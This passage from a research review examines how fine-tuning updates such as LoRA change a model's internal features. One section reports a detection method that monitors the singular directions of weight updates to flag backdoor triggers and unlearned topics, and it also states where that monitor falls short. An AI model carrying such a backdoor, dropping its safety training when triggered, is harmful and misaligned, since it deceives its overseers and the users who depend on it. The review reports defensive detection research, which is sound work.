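*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested rank more directly by training Gemma-2-9B on the same 10,000 instructions with ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32. The study subtracted the base model's activations from each adapted model's and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many directions, called features, of which only a few are active at once. The study then compared each of the 16,384 features with the most similar feature in an autoencoder trained on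 the base model.

The best matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.07 at every rank. Training loss fell from 1.13 at rank 4 to 0.99 at rank 32, so the larger adapters learned more, but their features looked no more novel.

Those similarities are almost what random vectors would produce. The paper gives the random baseline as roughly zero, which is the average cosine between two random vectors, but the best match among 16,384 random vectors in 3,584 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.067. The paper also compares 256-dimensional subspaces and finds an average angle of 74 degrees, while random subspaces would give about 77. A measure this close to its random baseline may be unable to detect reuse, so we can conclude little from its staying flat as rank changes.

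### Where the weights change

The largest weight changes might show where to look for a mechanism even if the spectrum doesn't identify one, but Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) give reasons for caution in *Not How Many, But Which*. They froze LoRA's A matrices and trained only a small subset of the entries in B, chosen either at random or by a score based on gradients at the start of training. They call the high-scoring subset a "circuit", but it is a set of adapter weights, not a traced computation.

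The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The supervised run trained 50,000 numbers and the reinforcement-learning run trained 10,000.

| Training and test | Before training | Random selection | Selection by average gradient | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, average of seven tests | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |

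Almost any selection worked under supervised training, but under reinforcement learning the model learned almost nothing with the random selection and did as well with the high-scoring one as with full LoRA.

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to how consistent the gradients are. In supervised training on maths, gradients from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, depending on the model. In reinforcement learning it was about zero, so most weights moved back and forth with little net change. Only weights whose gradients kept the same sign moved far.

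The high-scoring weights moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones under reinforcement learning, so the size of a change carries some information. But when the researchers trained only random weights, the total change was similar to that of the high-scoring weights, yet the model's predictions on maths text hardly changed. The location of the changes was also misleading. Between 70% and 98% of the high-scoring weights were in the first five layers, but the predictions that researchers can read from each layer changed most in the later ones. Small early changes can evidently build up as they pass through the network.

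In fully trained adapters, setting the highest-scoring entries of B to zero reduced accuracy faster than zeroing the same number of random entries. This is causal evidence that the score identifies weights that matter, though some of the difference may arise because the high-scoring weights had grown larger, so zeroing them removed more of the update.

The gradients also had a higher effective rank under reinforcement learning (7.7 to 21.8) than under supervised training (2.0 to 5.8). Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally, so its higher rank is weak evidence that it is more likely to build something new. Much of the extra rank probably comes from noise, which would also help explain why researchers can truncate the final updates so heavily.

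### Reading trained behaviour from the update

The best evidence for spectra concerns individual directions, not rank. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) showed that one can use the top singular vectors of ΔW to identify what a model was trained to do, without access to the training data.

They decompose the updates to two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix, and keep the top 20 output directions of each. As the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They then flag any new input that produces a similarity outside these ranges.

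If a new ordinary conversation brings the total to n, it has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a record high or low for a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model abandon its safety training) and models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic.

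| Fine-tuned models | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor, fifth trigger type | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoors, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement-learning backdoors | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.2% | 0.74% |
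| Unlearned harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The fifth LoRA trigger probably did badly because its words were common in the ordinary conversations. Results were much better with different words.

These directions are more informative than the size of the change in activations. On five models with reinforcement-learning backdoors, a baseline that measured only the distance between the fine-tuned and base models' activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggers at a 2% false-alarm rate. The singular vectors caught at least 98.7% in every model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the pretrained ones, detection was perfect for some models and near chance for others.

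They also used the method to audit three released chat models. For each direction, they had a language model summarise what the highest-scoring conversations had in common, and likewise the lowest-scoring ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen then used emoji in half of 50 suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

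The audit found no direction matching political content, although such content made up at least 1.7% of the sampled training data for OLMo. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that having a topic in the data may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. This kind of audit also can't discover a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations the researchers supply.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They studied the product of each attention head's value and output matrices, which avoids the change-of-basis problem from the previous section. They projected its singular vectors into the shared space and described each one as a combination of a few text concepts.

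Gentile and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to recognise flowers, pets or birds. The heads' own singular vectors changed very little under both full fine-tuning and LoRA, while a language model rated most singular vectors of ΔW as matching the training subject. The leading ones for pets corresponded to concepts such as "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau". They conclude that fine-tuning mainly re-weights a stable set of features.

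A few directions may be enough because the rest contribute little. *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained LoRA update's effect on its task is concentrated in a few singular directions, and that many of the others are neutral or harmful.

### Tracking a behaviour and building a mechanism

The same ΔW can strengthen an existing pairing of input and output or create a new one, depending on the pretrained weights. A monitor built from ΔW alone would pick the same direction in both cases, so a direction that tracks a trained behaviour need not be a new mechanism.

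The unlearning results show this difference. The top directions respond to questions about Harry Potter, a subject that the training was supposed to remove. The fine-tuned model must still recognise the subject for this to happen, and it learned to do that in pretraining. The directions therefore seem to track a new response to a subject the model already recognised. Qwen's emoji directions could similarly reflect a stronger preference for symbols that the pretrained model could already use.

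The CLIP results are limited in a different way, because Gentile and colleagues describe every direction using concepts from CLIP's own text encoder. This works well for finding familiar concepts in an update, but it can't be used to describe a feature for which the model had no concept.

Backdoors are better candidates for construction, because nothing in pretraining would have made the trigger a signal to drop safety training. Even so, the update may only link the model's existing abilities to recognise the trigger words and to comply with a request. That link would count as a new mechanism, but researchers would have to confirm it by ablation, because detecting the trigger doesn't show that the link exists.

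None of these studies measures update rank and circuit novelty together across tasks where researchers know in advance whether the model has to build something new. The two-step arithmetic task from Wang, Hu and colleagues would be a good place to start. Their pretrained model solved 0.9% of problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, and rank-32 LoRA raised this to 64.7%. Of the 100 strongest edges in the two-step circuit, 69 were also among the 100 strongest in the combined circuits for the separate operations.

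For a controlled comparison like the one proposed in the previous section, researchers could teach one copy of the model both operations separately, then train that copy and an untouched one on the two-step problems. The first copy would mainly have to link the two skills, while the second would also have to improve at each skill.
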